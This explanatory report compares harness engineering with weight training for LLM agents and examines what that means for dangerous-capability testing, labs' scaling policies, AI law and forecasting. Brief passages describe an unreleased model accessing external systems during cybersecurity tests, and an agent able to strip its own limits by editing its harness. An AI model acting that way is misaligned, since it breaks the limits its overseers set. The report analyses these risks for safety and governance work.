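An agent that uses tools can gather information over several steps, which may give training more to teach. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a search tool. They trained one copy with GRPO on 200 questions from HotpotQA and another to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. They then tested each version on 100 new questions of each type, allowing 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. The table shows how many questions each version answered correctly at least once.

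| Questions | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

The last type includes questions like the one about the producer of *Blow Out*, where the agent must first find a name and then look it up. On these questions, the untrained model and the one trained by reinforcement learning did about equally well with one attempt, but the trained model pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics.

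The difference is small, though. With reinforcement learning, the model gained five of the dependent questions and lost one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22 percent of the time. In mathematics, which the training did not cover, the same model gained three questions and lost three. The evidence for a difference between the two training methods is stronger. The reinforcement-learning model solved nine dependent questions that the imitation model did not, while the reverse was true of only one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 2 percent of the time.

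Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly shifted the model towards strategies it already had, and that most of the improvement was in how it used the search results. The better harness for the *Blow Out* question changed what the agent searched for. Reinforcement learning and a better harness can therefore improve different parts of the same kind of task.

In the narrow sense used here, any training changes a model's intelligence because it changes what the weights store, but the change is not always a gain. The imitation model answered four fewer dependent questions correctly after training on correct solutions to similar ones, and long training with GRPO reduced the number of competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve at all.

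### Prompts and weights on the same tasks

The GEPA paper by Agrawal and colleagues directly compares rewriting an agent's prompt with changing its weights. GEPA has a language model read the records of an agent's runs, describe what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. It keeps prompts that do best on some tasks even if their average scores are lower, which can preserve useful ideas. GRPO, which changes the weights, had 24,000 runs. On the same tasks, GEPA scored up to about 20 points higher with up to 35 times fewer runs.

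GEPA probably learned faster because it used much more of the information in each run. In a case like *Blow Out*, the record shows the agent repeating its question, and one new sentence in the prompt may correct that. GRPO receives only a reward, so it needs to compare many attempts to identify which behaviour mattered. GEPA's faster learning is a strong result for developers with limited budgets, but it doesn't show that prompts can match weight training at every scale. Comparing average success also can't show which method adds more to the range of tasks an agent can do.

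In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 first rewrote the harness around GPT-OSS-120B. When the gains stalled, it switched to training a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights for the model. The table shows the results on three tasks.

| Task | At the start | After harness changes | After weight training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 191 Chinese criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
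| Speeding up a program for a graphics chip (running time in microseconds) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Cleaning up data on gene activity (quality score, maximum 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The harness changes produced most of the improvement on the legal and biological tasks, while weight training produced nearly all of it on the graphics-chip task. But the experiment had no version that trained only the weights, so training might have achieved some of the harness's gains by itself. It also had no harness-only version that received the extra computation used for training. On the legal task, the training rewards came from running the model's programs on the test cases, so the 70.1 percent is not a score on unseen cases.

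The agent's outputs also make the division less clear than the table suggests. On the legal task, the harness changes added a conventional text classifier fitted to the training examples. GPT-OSS-120B's weights stayed fixed, but the harness now contained another, much simpler trained model. On the gene task, the improvement after weight training came with two lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative ones, as real counts require. The harness search had never proposed this step, which Hebbar and colleagues take as evidence that training adds knowledge no harness could. But anyone can paste those two lines into the original model's harness, so the improvement could work without the new weights, even though training helped to find it.

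### Moving a gain from the harness into the weights

Developers can deliberately turn leverage into intelligence. A good harness may let an agent succeed at tasks it used to fail, and developers can then train the model on the successful runs. If the model learns to behave the same way without the harness's help, the gain has moved from the harness into the weights.

In *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026), a language model analysed runs to improve the harness, and GRPO used the same runs to train Qwen3.5-9B. The training compared attempts at the same task under successive harnesses. If Qwen failed under an earlier harness but succeeded under a later one, it learned to favour what it had done under the later one. The harness search needed these runs anyway, so training required no additional ones.

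On GAIA, harness changes alone raised the model's best score from 20.3 to 37.4 percent, and adding weight training brought it to 41.7. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, harness changes raised the score from 36 to 49 percent, and adding training brought it to 54. Training added about 4 or 5 points after harness changes had added 13 to 17. Each test had only about 100 tasks, and the team measured the gains on the same tasks it used to make the improvements, so it is unclear how much would carry over to new ones.

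A more informative experiment removed parts of the harness after training. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to repair software. During training, a stronger model supplied written advice for particular tasks, and another improved the agent's tools and automatic reminders. They then tested the model without the advice on three sets of unfamiliar repairs.

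The effect of the advice depended on how much of the answer it gave away. Ordinary GRPO, with no advice, led to an average success rate of 35.3 percent. Advice that explained why a repair strategy applied, without naming the code to change, raised the rate to 38.3 percent. Hints close to the answer produced more successes during training but lowered the final rate to 32.7 percent. Those hints let the model skip finding the faulty code and working out a change, so it got less practice at both. The model therefore retained more useful knowledge in its weights from the explanations than from the hints.

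The tools behaved differently. The next table gives two trained models' average success on the three sets of repairs, each with the plain harness and with the harness that evolved during training. Neither model had the written advice at this point.

| How the model trained | Plain harness | Evolved harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the plain harness | 38.3% | 41.5% | 3.2 |
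| With the evolving harness | 39.1% | 44.9% | 5.7 |

Before any training, the model scored 31.1 percent in the plain harness. The complete method added 13.8 points, of which 8.0 remained when the team removed the evolved tools. The other 5.7 points depended on having the tools, but the same tools added only 3.2 points for the model that had trained without them. Learning to use the tools accounts for roughly the remaining 2.5 points, and that gain appears only when the trained weights and the tools are used together.

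Training also created a problem that a change to the harness corrected. As training went on, the weaker model ran fewer tests on its repairs, even though it had a testing tool and reminders to use it. The stronger model then changed the tool for preparing a repair to run the relevant tests automatically. This improved results without the weaker model having to relearn to run tests itself.

These figures come from one small model and one training run of each kind, but they are good evidence that a gain can't always be divided between weights and harness. Each can add something alone, and the two together can add more than the sum of their separate gains. A developer who tests such a model only in a plain harness will miss that extra gain.

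### A fixed model with unlimited memory

There is also a theoretical argument that training never adds anything a harness couldn't. A language model can't by itself carry out computations that need unlimited memory, because its context window is limited. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Dale Schuurmans showed that an external memory removes this limit. He connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory it could read and write, and used prompts to make it simulate a universal Turing machine.

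A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads one symbol at a time. It then writes a new symbol, moves one place and changes state, all according to the symbol it read and its current state. A universal Turing machine can run any program, given enough time and memory. The one Schuurmans chose has 15 states and two symbols, so the model has to respond correctly in only 30 situations. The memory holds the program and all intermediate results, so with the right contents there, the fixed model can compute anything that any computer can.

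If capability meant only possibility in principle, training could then add nothing to it. But this argument has the same weakness as the earlier chess example, because the model does only clerical work. The memory could even hold the weights of a far stronger model, and any model that could follow the 30 rules could carry out the stronger model's arithmetic. The argument therefore applies equally to strong and weak models.

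It also ignores speed, reliability and price. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. If the fixed model could perform one operation per second, the first token would take more than 6,000 years, and a Turing machine would need many steps for each operation. Errors would be a problem too. People who ask whether a model can find a software bug want to know whether it will do so reliably, at an acceptable price and speed. Training can make a large difference to that even if it doesn't change what is possible in principle.

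The argument also doesn't show where the right program would come from. A new laptop can run any chess program, but it can't play chess until someone writes and installs one. Likewise, a suitable harness might exist that no known search would find.

### The remaining practical differences

Harness changes are usually faster to make than weight changes. A harness search can finish in hours, while Wen and colleagues needed 32 graphics processors for over two weeks to repeat one reinforcement-learning run, and their model still fell short of the published score. But once training has taught a model a procedure, the model no longer has to read it on every task, so each task may cost less.

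Harness changes are also easier to undo one at a time. A developer can delete one rule from a prompt and keep the rest. Restoring an old version of the weights or detaching a LoRA adapter removes everything the model learned in that round of training, and developers have no equally simple way to remove only one unwanted habit.

Both training and harness edits can make an agent fail problems it used to solve. In *HarnessX*, GPT-5.4 began at 73.8 percent on GAIA and fell to 49.5 percent after 15 rounds of edits to a single harness. The edits helped some tasks but gradually harmed others. When the system kept several harnesses and sent each task to the one most likely to suit it, the score rose to 87.4 percent. Developers could also keep several sets of weights, but storing and running them usually costs more than keeping several prompts and tools.

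Changing the weights does not always produce broader gains than changing the harness. In the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, reinforcement learning on search questions left mathematics coverage at exactly 84 out of 100. DAPO-Qwen-32B's mathematics training did not help on Minerva. But Yue and colleagues found large first-attempt gains on a mathematics test they had not used for training. The clearest difference is that improved weights can carry a gain into a new harness, while an improved harness can sometimes carry one to a new model. The 8.0 points that remained without the tools are an example of the first. For the second, Tang and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the base model with their finished harness and came within one point of the original result on each set of repairs.

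People can read a harness change, but they usually have to infer from the model's behaviour what training changed. Being able to read a change still doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a warning. In one *HarnessX* experiment on customer service for a telecoms company, the system kept adding reminders to the agent's instructions. Its reviewing model flagged the risk after five changes in a row of this type, but approved a sixth. The new reminder conflicted with earlier ones, and the agent's score fell from 94.7 to 80.7 percent. The system later found the conflict in the records and replaced the reminders, which would have been much harder if the same rules had been spread across billions of weights.

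## Safety tests, risk thresholds and law when weights stay the same

Before releasing a powerful model, developers usually test whether it could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Each test measures the model in one harness on one date. Suppose a developer adds strong safeguards to any model that solves at least 50 of 100 dangerous tasks, and its new model solves 40. Six months after release, somebody builds a harness in which the same model solves 60. The original score was accurate, but it no longer shows what people can do with the model.

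The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get out of a model and what someone else could get out of it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure it in 2024 with agents built on GPT-4. OpenAI's further training of the model raised the agents' scores much more than METR's work on the harness did. On that evidence, testers could reasonably worry more about new training than about new harnesses. But GPT-6 Astra later gained 36 points or more on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness, so testers can no longer assume the gap is small.

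### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A developer that hosts a model keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access to the model. It can look for misuse, ban users, add filters, or withdraw the model if a new harness makes it dangerous. Customers can still build their own harnesses, and the developer may see only the calls to the model, not the code that makes them. But these harnesses stop working if the developer stops answering their calls.

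Nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. If a developer retires a hosted model after a year, the model only has to be safe in the harnesses that exist during that year, but a downloadable model also has to be safe in every harness built later. The decision to release downloadable weights therefore depends on forecasting future harnesses as well as testing the model in current ones. The same problem would arise if someone stole a hosted model's weights.

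Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, testers adjust their methods to the access outsiders will have. For example, if OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also try training the model further. Releasing an existing model's weights can itself require a new assessment.

A company can switch off a harness that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one it has published. If a dangerous harness becomes public, the developer of a hosted model can still block its use with that model. If the model is downloadable, no one can control the use of either the model or the harness.

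### Are harness gains safer than training gains?

People disagree about whether harness gains are the safer kind of progress, and the evidence gives each side some support. Some consider them safer because engineers can read a harness and undo changes to it, and the developer has already tested the model inside. Others consider them riskier because they are cheap and fast, outsiders can make them, and they don't trigger checks that depend on training.

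Changes to a harness are easier to inspect than changes to weights. Ding and colleagues could read the household-robot harness's code and see that it had stopped calling its model. If training had put the same fixed recipes into the weights, they would have been much harder to find. But reading the code doesn't always show how the model will behave in the harness. For example, the step that left out the answer options in *Safety Under Scaffolding* could easily have looked harmless. Developers also can't read harnesses that outsiders keep private.

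How easily a change can be reversed depends more on who holds copies of the agent than on whether the change is in the harness or the weights. A company can restore an old prompt in minutes, but it can also switch a hosted product back to last month's weights. Harness changes are easier to reverse mainly when only one behavior needs removing. Neither kind of reversal undoes what the agent has already done, such as breaking into a network or sending out stolen files.

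In principle, the tested model does limit the risk, because fixed weights put some cap on what any harness can achieve. But safety tests measure performance in the harnesses the testers used, not the cap. The original model's cap also no longer applies if the harness can call a stronger model. The experiments on Terminal-Bench and the hard HotpotQA questions suggest that the cap can be close to the first results, but on ARC-AGI-3 it was much further away.

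There is a strong case that outsiders can improve an agent's harness with few resources. The Meta-Harness searches took a few hours, and NVIDIA built its game-playing harness around an Anthropic model. Anyone with access to a model can try something similar, while only a few companies can train a leading model. But harness work doesn't always produce large gains, and the differences in performance between programming harnesses are small.

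Harness gains are probably easier to control than training gains when the model is hosted, the developer makes the change and somebody tests the result. For downloadable models, the people who worry about harness gains have the better argument, because the developer can't choose the harness, may never see it and can't withdraw the weights after release.

### Anthropic's old triggers

Whether harness gains escape training-based checks depends on what the checks are. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Such a commitment works only if the company tests often enough to notice when a model is approaching that level.

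Anthropic's earlier rules therefore required new comprehensive tests after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods, or a fixed period of accumulated improvements made after the main training run. Anthropic extended this period from three months to six in October 2024.

The second trigger mattered most for harnesses, because a calendar rule covers harness improvements without anyone having to measure them. But such a rule treats a month with no progress the same as one in which someone finds a much better harness.

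Anthropic extended the period because the three-month schedule had led teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also reports that one round of tests finished three days late. The company says the extra time let its teams improve their elicitation and produced better evaluations. A developer with limited staff has to choose between testing often with an ordinary harness and testing less often with a good one.

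On the same page, Anthropic admits that the harnesses for some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N, in which the system generates several answers and keeps the best. The company judged the risk of seriously underestimating its models to be low. But leaving out best-of-N can greatly lower scores on tasks where success is easy to check.

### The sixfold buffer

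The first version of the policy also had a safety buffer, which was meant to detect danger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous level. Together with the fourfold trigger, this left some room for error. If a model passed its tests exactly a sixfold increase away from the dangerous level, it would be tested again after a fourfold increase, when it was still a 1.5-fold increase away.

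A better harness could use up that room without any training. If it improved the model more than a 1.5-fold increase in training compute would, the model could cross the dangerous level before the compute trigger required new tests. The calendar trigger gave some protection, but a harness can improve a great deal within six months, and sometimes within a day.

Anthropic found that it couldn't show the buffer existed. In one risk area, its evaluations had not been designed to establish a sixfold margin, and its methods couldn't confidently predict the effect of further scaling, so it relied on observations and rough predictions. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed buffer, along with a rule about using 1 percent of compute for elicitation.

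The replacement rules were more flexible. Testers had to put in as much effort as they expected from likely attackers, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This safety margin no longer had a number that outsiders could check.

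### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has neither of the old triggers. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released Anthropic models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It must include evaluations of each model's capabilities and behaviour, an account of the safeguards, and a judgement of the remaining risk.

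Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research.

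The policy doesn't make clear whether a new harness for an old model would require one of these extra analyses. If "model" means only the weights, Anthropic hasn't released a new one, but if it means the model as people use it, a large gain could count. The dispute about what a capability belongs to could therefore affect whether Anthropic has to do the analysis. In either case, the next Risk Report should cover the model again.

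Anthropic's report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report can appear six months later. If Anthropic introduced a much better harness the day after one report's cut-off date, the public might not read about its effect for about seven months. Anthropic can voluntarily include newer information in a report, and it could act on the risk much sooner.

Some of the policy's other rules cover harness gains more clearly because they concern what a system does. For example, any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research has to appear in a Risk Report. A new harness could make a model suitable for that work without changing its weights.

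The threshold for automated AI research works similarly. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If agents started doing most of the company's research because of better memory and tools, their effect would count towards this threshold even if nobody had retrained the model.

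The current policy, however, is less specific about elicitation than the October 2024 version. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, but it has no rule about which harness to use or how many attempts to allow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the whole approach rests on trust because the company can change the contents at any time, and he calls it a plan of action and not a set of commitments. Anthropic argues that its methods and the models change too quickly for fixed rules, and its experience with the sixfold buffer partly supports this. But a requirement to name the harness and state the number of attempts would be easy to keep as methods changed.

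### OpenAI's lower bound

OpenAI's policy deals with harnesses more directly than the other two companies' policies do. Its evaluations are meant to approximate everything an attacker could get from the model, so testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best scaffolds currently available. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds keep improving. It says it follows new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed.

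OpenAI can be required to run new safety tests even when a model's weights stay the same. One trigger is deploying an agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's employees can use it. Another is adding significant new features that make an existing model's earlier assessment no longer applicable. Giving an old model a new memory system and a set of security tools could therefore require new tests, though a minor prompt edit almost certainly wouldn't. An internal body called the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

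These rules apply to OpenAI's own deployments. If an outsider builds a better harness for an OpenAI model, the company hasn't changed anything, so its only relevant promise is to monitor new techniques and reassess when needed. OpenAI sets no deadline for reassessing and doesn't say how large a gain would require it.

OpenAI's thresholds also count tools as part of what makes a model dangerous. One way to reach Critical, the highest level of cybersecurity risk, is for a "tool-augmented model" to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In September 2026, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold, and described the ability as one Astra has "with the right tools and access". This description is close to the dispositional account of capability.

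A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company meets its legal duties. In it, OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't give their size. In practice, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had. This is sensible given the elicitation gap, since testers who are still finding better harnesses can't be sure how much more the model can do.

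A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the 2025 framework isn't much of a commitment because OpenAI didn't say how confident it must be that its safeguards work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

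Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds protections. As another form of safety margin, the company uses early-warning evaluations to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies protections before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 the company added tracked capability levels, another type of threshold, in some areas.

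In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which were goals much like Anthropic's. The February 2025 version dealt with harnesses more directly. The company said it would try to give models suitable scaffolding during tests, so that the results would reflect the systems people were likely to build with them. It also said it might test more often if faster progress made its safety buffer inadequate.

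Google DeepMind's web page *Frontier safety* now describes a broader aim of detecting dangerous capability levels throughout a model's lifecycle. The lifecycle continues after release, so this aim covers a model that becomes more dangerous because of a new harness. But outsiders can't tell from this aim how large a gain from a harness has to be before the company tests again.

| Company | Elicitation | Safety margin | Repeat testing |
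|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant effort, with no required harness | No fixed size | Risk Report every 3–6 months, with extra analyses for much more capable or riskier models |
| OpenAI | Best available scaffolds, with results treated as a lower bound | No fixed size | After significant changes to a deployment, including new features |
| Google DeepMind | Suitable scaffolding (2025 version) | Early warning before a critical level | Throughout the model's lifecycle |

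Other developers' policies often have less on the subject. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on accountability in 12 developers' policies, but on how often to test in only nine and on elicitation in only seven. A policy can therefore set a clear danger threshold without any rule about how hard testers must try to reach it.

### How large a safety margin should be

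None of the three companies now publishes a fixed margin for later harness improvements, probably because a large margin would require safeguards even for weak models. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 60 of 100 tasks. If the developer expects future harnesses to add up to 20 points, it should add safeguards when the score reaches 40. If it allows for the 36 points that Astra gained at its highest reasoning setting, it should add them at 24. A margin of 80 points would require safeguards for a model that solves nothing.

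No single safety margin can work for every test, because harness effects vary so much between tasks. Developers could instead base the margin on how quickly scores are still rising on each test. If a team's latest month of harness work added 15 points, the model can probably score much higher, and a large margin makes sense. If three independent teams have each worked for a month and added only a point, a smaller margin is reasonable, though attackers may still find something that all three missed, particularly if they have more time.

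A margin also has to allow for bigger budgets than the testers used. Testers who stop after ten attempts per task can estimate the results of 100, but the estimate is poor for tasks the model has never solved. Developers can partly solve this for hosted models by limiting how much anyone can use them. Such limits don't work for downloadable weights, because an attacker can keep running them until the money runs out.

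Running full tests after every harness edit would be too expensive, especially when they require laboratory work or human experts. OpenAI's policy usefully separates automated evaluations, which are cheap enough to repeat often, from slower "deep dives" that check them. A developer could run the automated tests after each significant harness change and do a deep dive only if scores move by more than an agreed amount. For example, if repeated runs of an unchanged agent usually stay within 3 points of one another, a rise of 10 points would justify a deep dive even if the weights hadn't changed.

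### European law and the one-third rule

Laws on advanced AI mostly identify the models they cover by training compute. Regulators can estimate this number before release, and it doesn't depend on how anyone later uses the model. No comparable number exists for harnesses, so these laws are poorly suited to harness improvements.

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system built with it. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which gives its provider, the company legally responsible for it, extra duties. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, another company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

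If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modifier would have to use more than 10²⁵. A company that fine-tuned the model with 10²² operations would use about a thousandth of that limit. A company that only built a new harness would use no training compute, so it would not become the provider of the model under this rule, however much the agent's score rose. It could still have duties as the provider of an AI system, for example if it sold the agent for a use that the Act classes as high-risk.

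The original developer has further duties, which can apply when only the harness changes. OpenAI's governance framework describes how the company follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The framework gives the example of OpenAI's systems using the model in a new way that materially increases risk. A powerful new harness from OpenAI could qualify.

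An outsider's harness might qualify too, because the examples in OpenAI's framework aren't a complete list and a public demonstration that an old model can now carry out dangerous attacks would be good evidence against the earlier assessment. OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe to or safer than another under the code's criteria, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exception makes some sense for a hosted model that OpenAI is about to replace, but less if the old model would stay available.

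### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not building a harness. An outside company that builds a harness therefore doesn't become a frontier developer, even if its agent performs much better than the original developer's.

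The original developer has to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers have to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. A harness improvement isn't obviously a modification of the model, but the law doesn't prevent a developer from counting it as one.

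In its framework, OpenAI promises to update a model's report when integrations increase the risk, but only if the model is subject to the EU's Act. More generally, OpenAI says it may run lighter tests when it has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has changed. A harness change could lead to those tests, but unlike the European duty, they are optional.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it also identifies frontier models by training compute. Improving only the harness is therefore unlikely to require a developer to publish a new report under the Act, unless the developer treats the result as a substantially modified model.

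Both states also require developers to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These duties depend mainly on what happened, not on when the developer last trained the model. If an agent with a new harness caused an incident covered by the law, the developer would have to report it even if the weights were the same. The reporting duties therefore cover harness gains only after an incident has occurred.

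### The vetoed bill that mentioned other software

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with the question more directly. It would have applied to very expensive models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to their "derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies with limited fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. A model in a new harness fits the last description.

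The bill would have placed the main duty on the model's original developer, who would have had to take reasonable care before release that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The developer would therefore have had to consider what other people's software might enable the model to do. The outside engineer who wrote the harness would not have counted as a developer under the bill without also training a covered model or fine-tuning one with a large amount of compute.

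This approach would have closed a gap in the compute-based definitions, but it would also have made developers of downloadable models responsible for software they couldn't see, written by people they had never met. Supporters could reply that the duty required no more than reasonable care, and that only the developer can decide whether to make the weights public. This reply is stronger for harnesses that a competent tester could have foreseen than for an unexpected discovery years later.

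| Law | The developer improves its harness | An outsider improves the harness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | May have to update its risk report | Doesn't become the model's provider, but the original developer may have to reassess |
| California, SB 53 | New report only if the result counts as substantially modified | No duty as a frontier developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
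| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Would have fallen within the duty of care | Main duty would have stayed with the original developer |

No law now in force requires a new safety test just because a harness has raised a score. This is sensible for small changes, but it lets a large change go unnoticed if the developer interprets "modified" narrowly. To reduce that risk without covering every prompt edit, a regulator could require developers to report any change to the weights or harness that raises results on agreed dangerous-capability tests by more than a stated amount.

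### Does harness code need the same protection as weights?

Developers protect weights because anyone who steals a copy gets the result of an enormous training run and can use it without restrictions. OpenAI encrypts its unreleased weights, logs access to them and requires approval from several people. Its list of critical assets names weights, training data and customer data as examples, but not harness code. If a harness can turn a fairly safe agent into a dangerous one, the harness may seem to need similar protection.

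Keeping a harness secret would be much harder than keeping weights secret. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so a limit on outgoing data can slow a thief down. The 503-line household-robot harness would take up perhaps 20 kilobytes, about ten million times less. Someone could email it or remember its main ideas. Many companies also have to give customers at least part of a harness, since programming agents often run on the customer's own computer.

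Keeping a harness secret would also achieve less than keeping weights secret. Someone without access to a model's weights can't easily recreate them, but a capable team may be able to rebuild a harness in days once it knows that the idea works. The exception is a harness that contains rare knowledge, such as a tested procedure for attacking power stations or making a pathogen. It deserves the same strict protection as a printed copy of that procedure.

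Protecting harnesses from tampering seems more important than keeping them secret. The harness often enforces the limits on an agent, such as which files it can open, when it must ask for permission and what the company records. Someone could remove those limits by changing a few lines, without touching the weights. An agent that edits its own harness could also remove them, possibly by accident, if its developers let it edit the parts that enforce them. Self-Harness reduced this risk by marking in advance which parts the model could change.

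In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek. OpenAI tightened its sandboxing (isolation from other systems), network access and permissions in response, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. Most of these measures concern the software and systems around the model.

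Some existing security controls could protect harnesses from tampering. The safeguards Anthropic planned in 2024 included records of where software packages came from, security team reviews of infrastructure changes, and approval of programs before anyone could install them on staff computers. In its current policy, Anthropic also recommends that companies building the most advanced systems account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products, and for staff who might misuse them. An employee with such a tool doesn't need to steal the weights to get more out of the model than any customer can.

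## Counting harness gains in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters of AI progress often start from training compute because they can measure it and project its growth. This approach leaves out harness gains, since a better harness raises scores without using any training compute. To include them, a forecaster has to convert a rise in score into an equivalent amount of training compute and judge whether similar rises will continue.

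### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a unit for this conversion, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement that a technique brings. A tester takes a model trained with compute C and measures its score with and without the technique. The tester then estimates C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score. The gain is

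C′ / C.

The easiest way to estimate C′ is to compare the model with a larger one in the same family. On two sets of school mathematics problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised the scores of the 62-billion-weight version of Google's PaLM more than switching to the 540-billion-weight version did. Google trained both versions on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 540/62 times as much compute. The gain from the prompt was therefore about 9.

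If no model of the right size exists, the tester can interpolate. In another mathematics experiment, using roughly 200 times more training compute raised accuracy by 20 points, from 52 to 72 percent. A better way of training a checker, which picks the best of the model's candidate answers, added 8 points. If each point requires the same multiple of compute, the better checker is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

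Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques they surveyed into five types. The table gives one example of each, with the extra training it needed as a share of the original training compute.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | 1 to over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
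| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A trained checker rates 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

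Only some of this is leverage. Prompts and scaffolds don't change the weights, but the data techniques work entirely by changing them, and the tools and checkers in the table also needed some training.

According to a summary of the study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, some techniques were worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, at less than 1 percent of the cost. That figure excludes engineers' work and the extra computation on every use. The tree-searching agent let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on the programming test, but at about 80 times the usual running cost. That is worth paying for a handful of difficult programs, but not for a service that answers millions of questions a day.

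These figures are out of date because they describe models such as GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4, and developers have since trained some of the same techniques into their models. Davidson and colleagues also worked from other researchers' papers rather than running their own experiments, and they warned that people who invent a technique may choose the tests on which it does best. The survey is good evidence that cheap improvements could be large in 2023, but a forecaster could not apply its figures to a new harness today.

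### Why the gains vary and don't multiply

The first row of the table describes Toolformer, which had 6.7 billion weights. With its tools, it did better on questions about facts, dates and arithmetic than GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. The tools did not significantly improve its translation, even though one of them was a translator. Its gain was therefore more than 20 on some tasks and about 1 on another.

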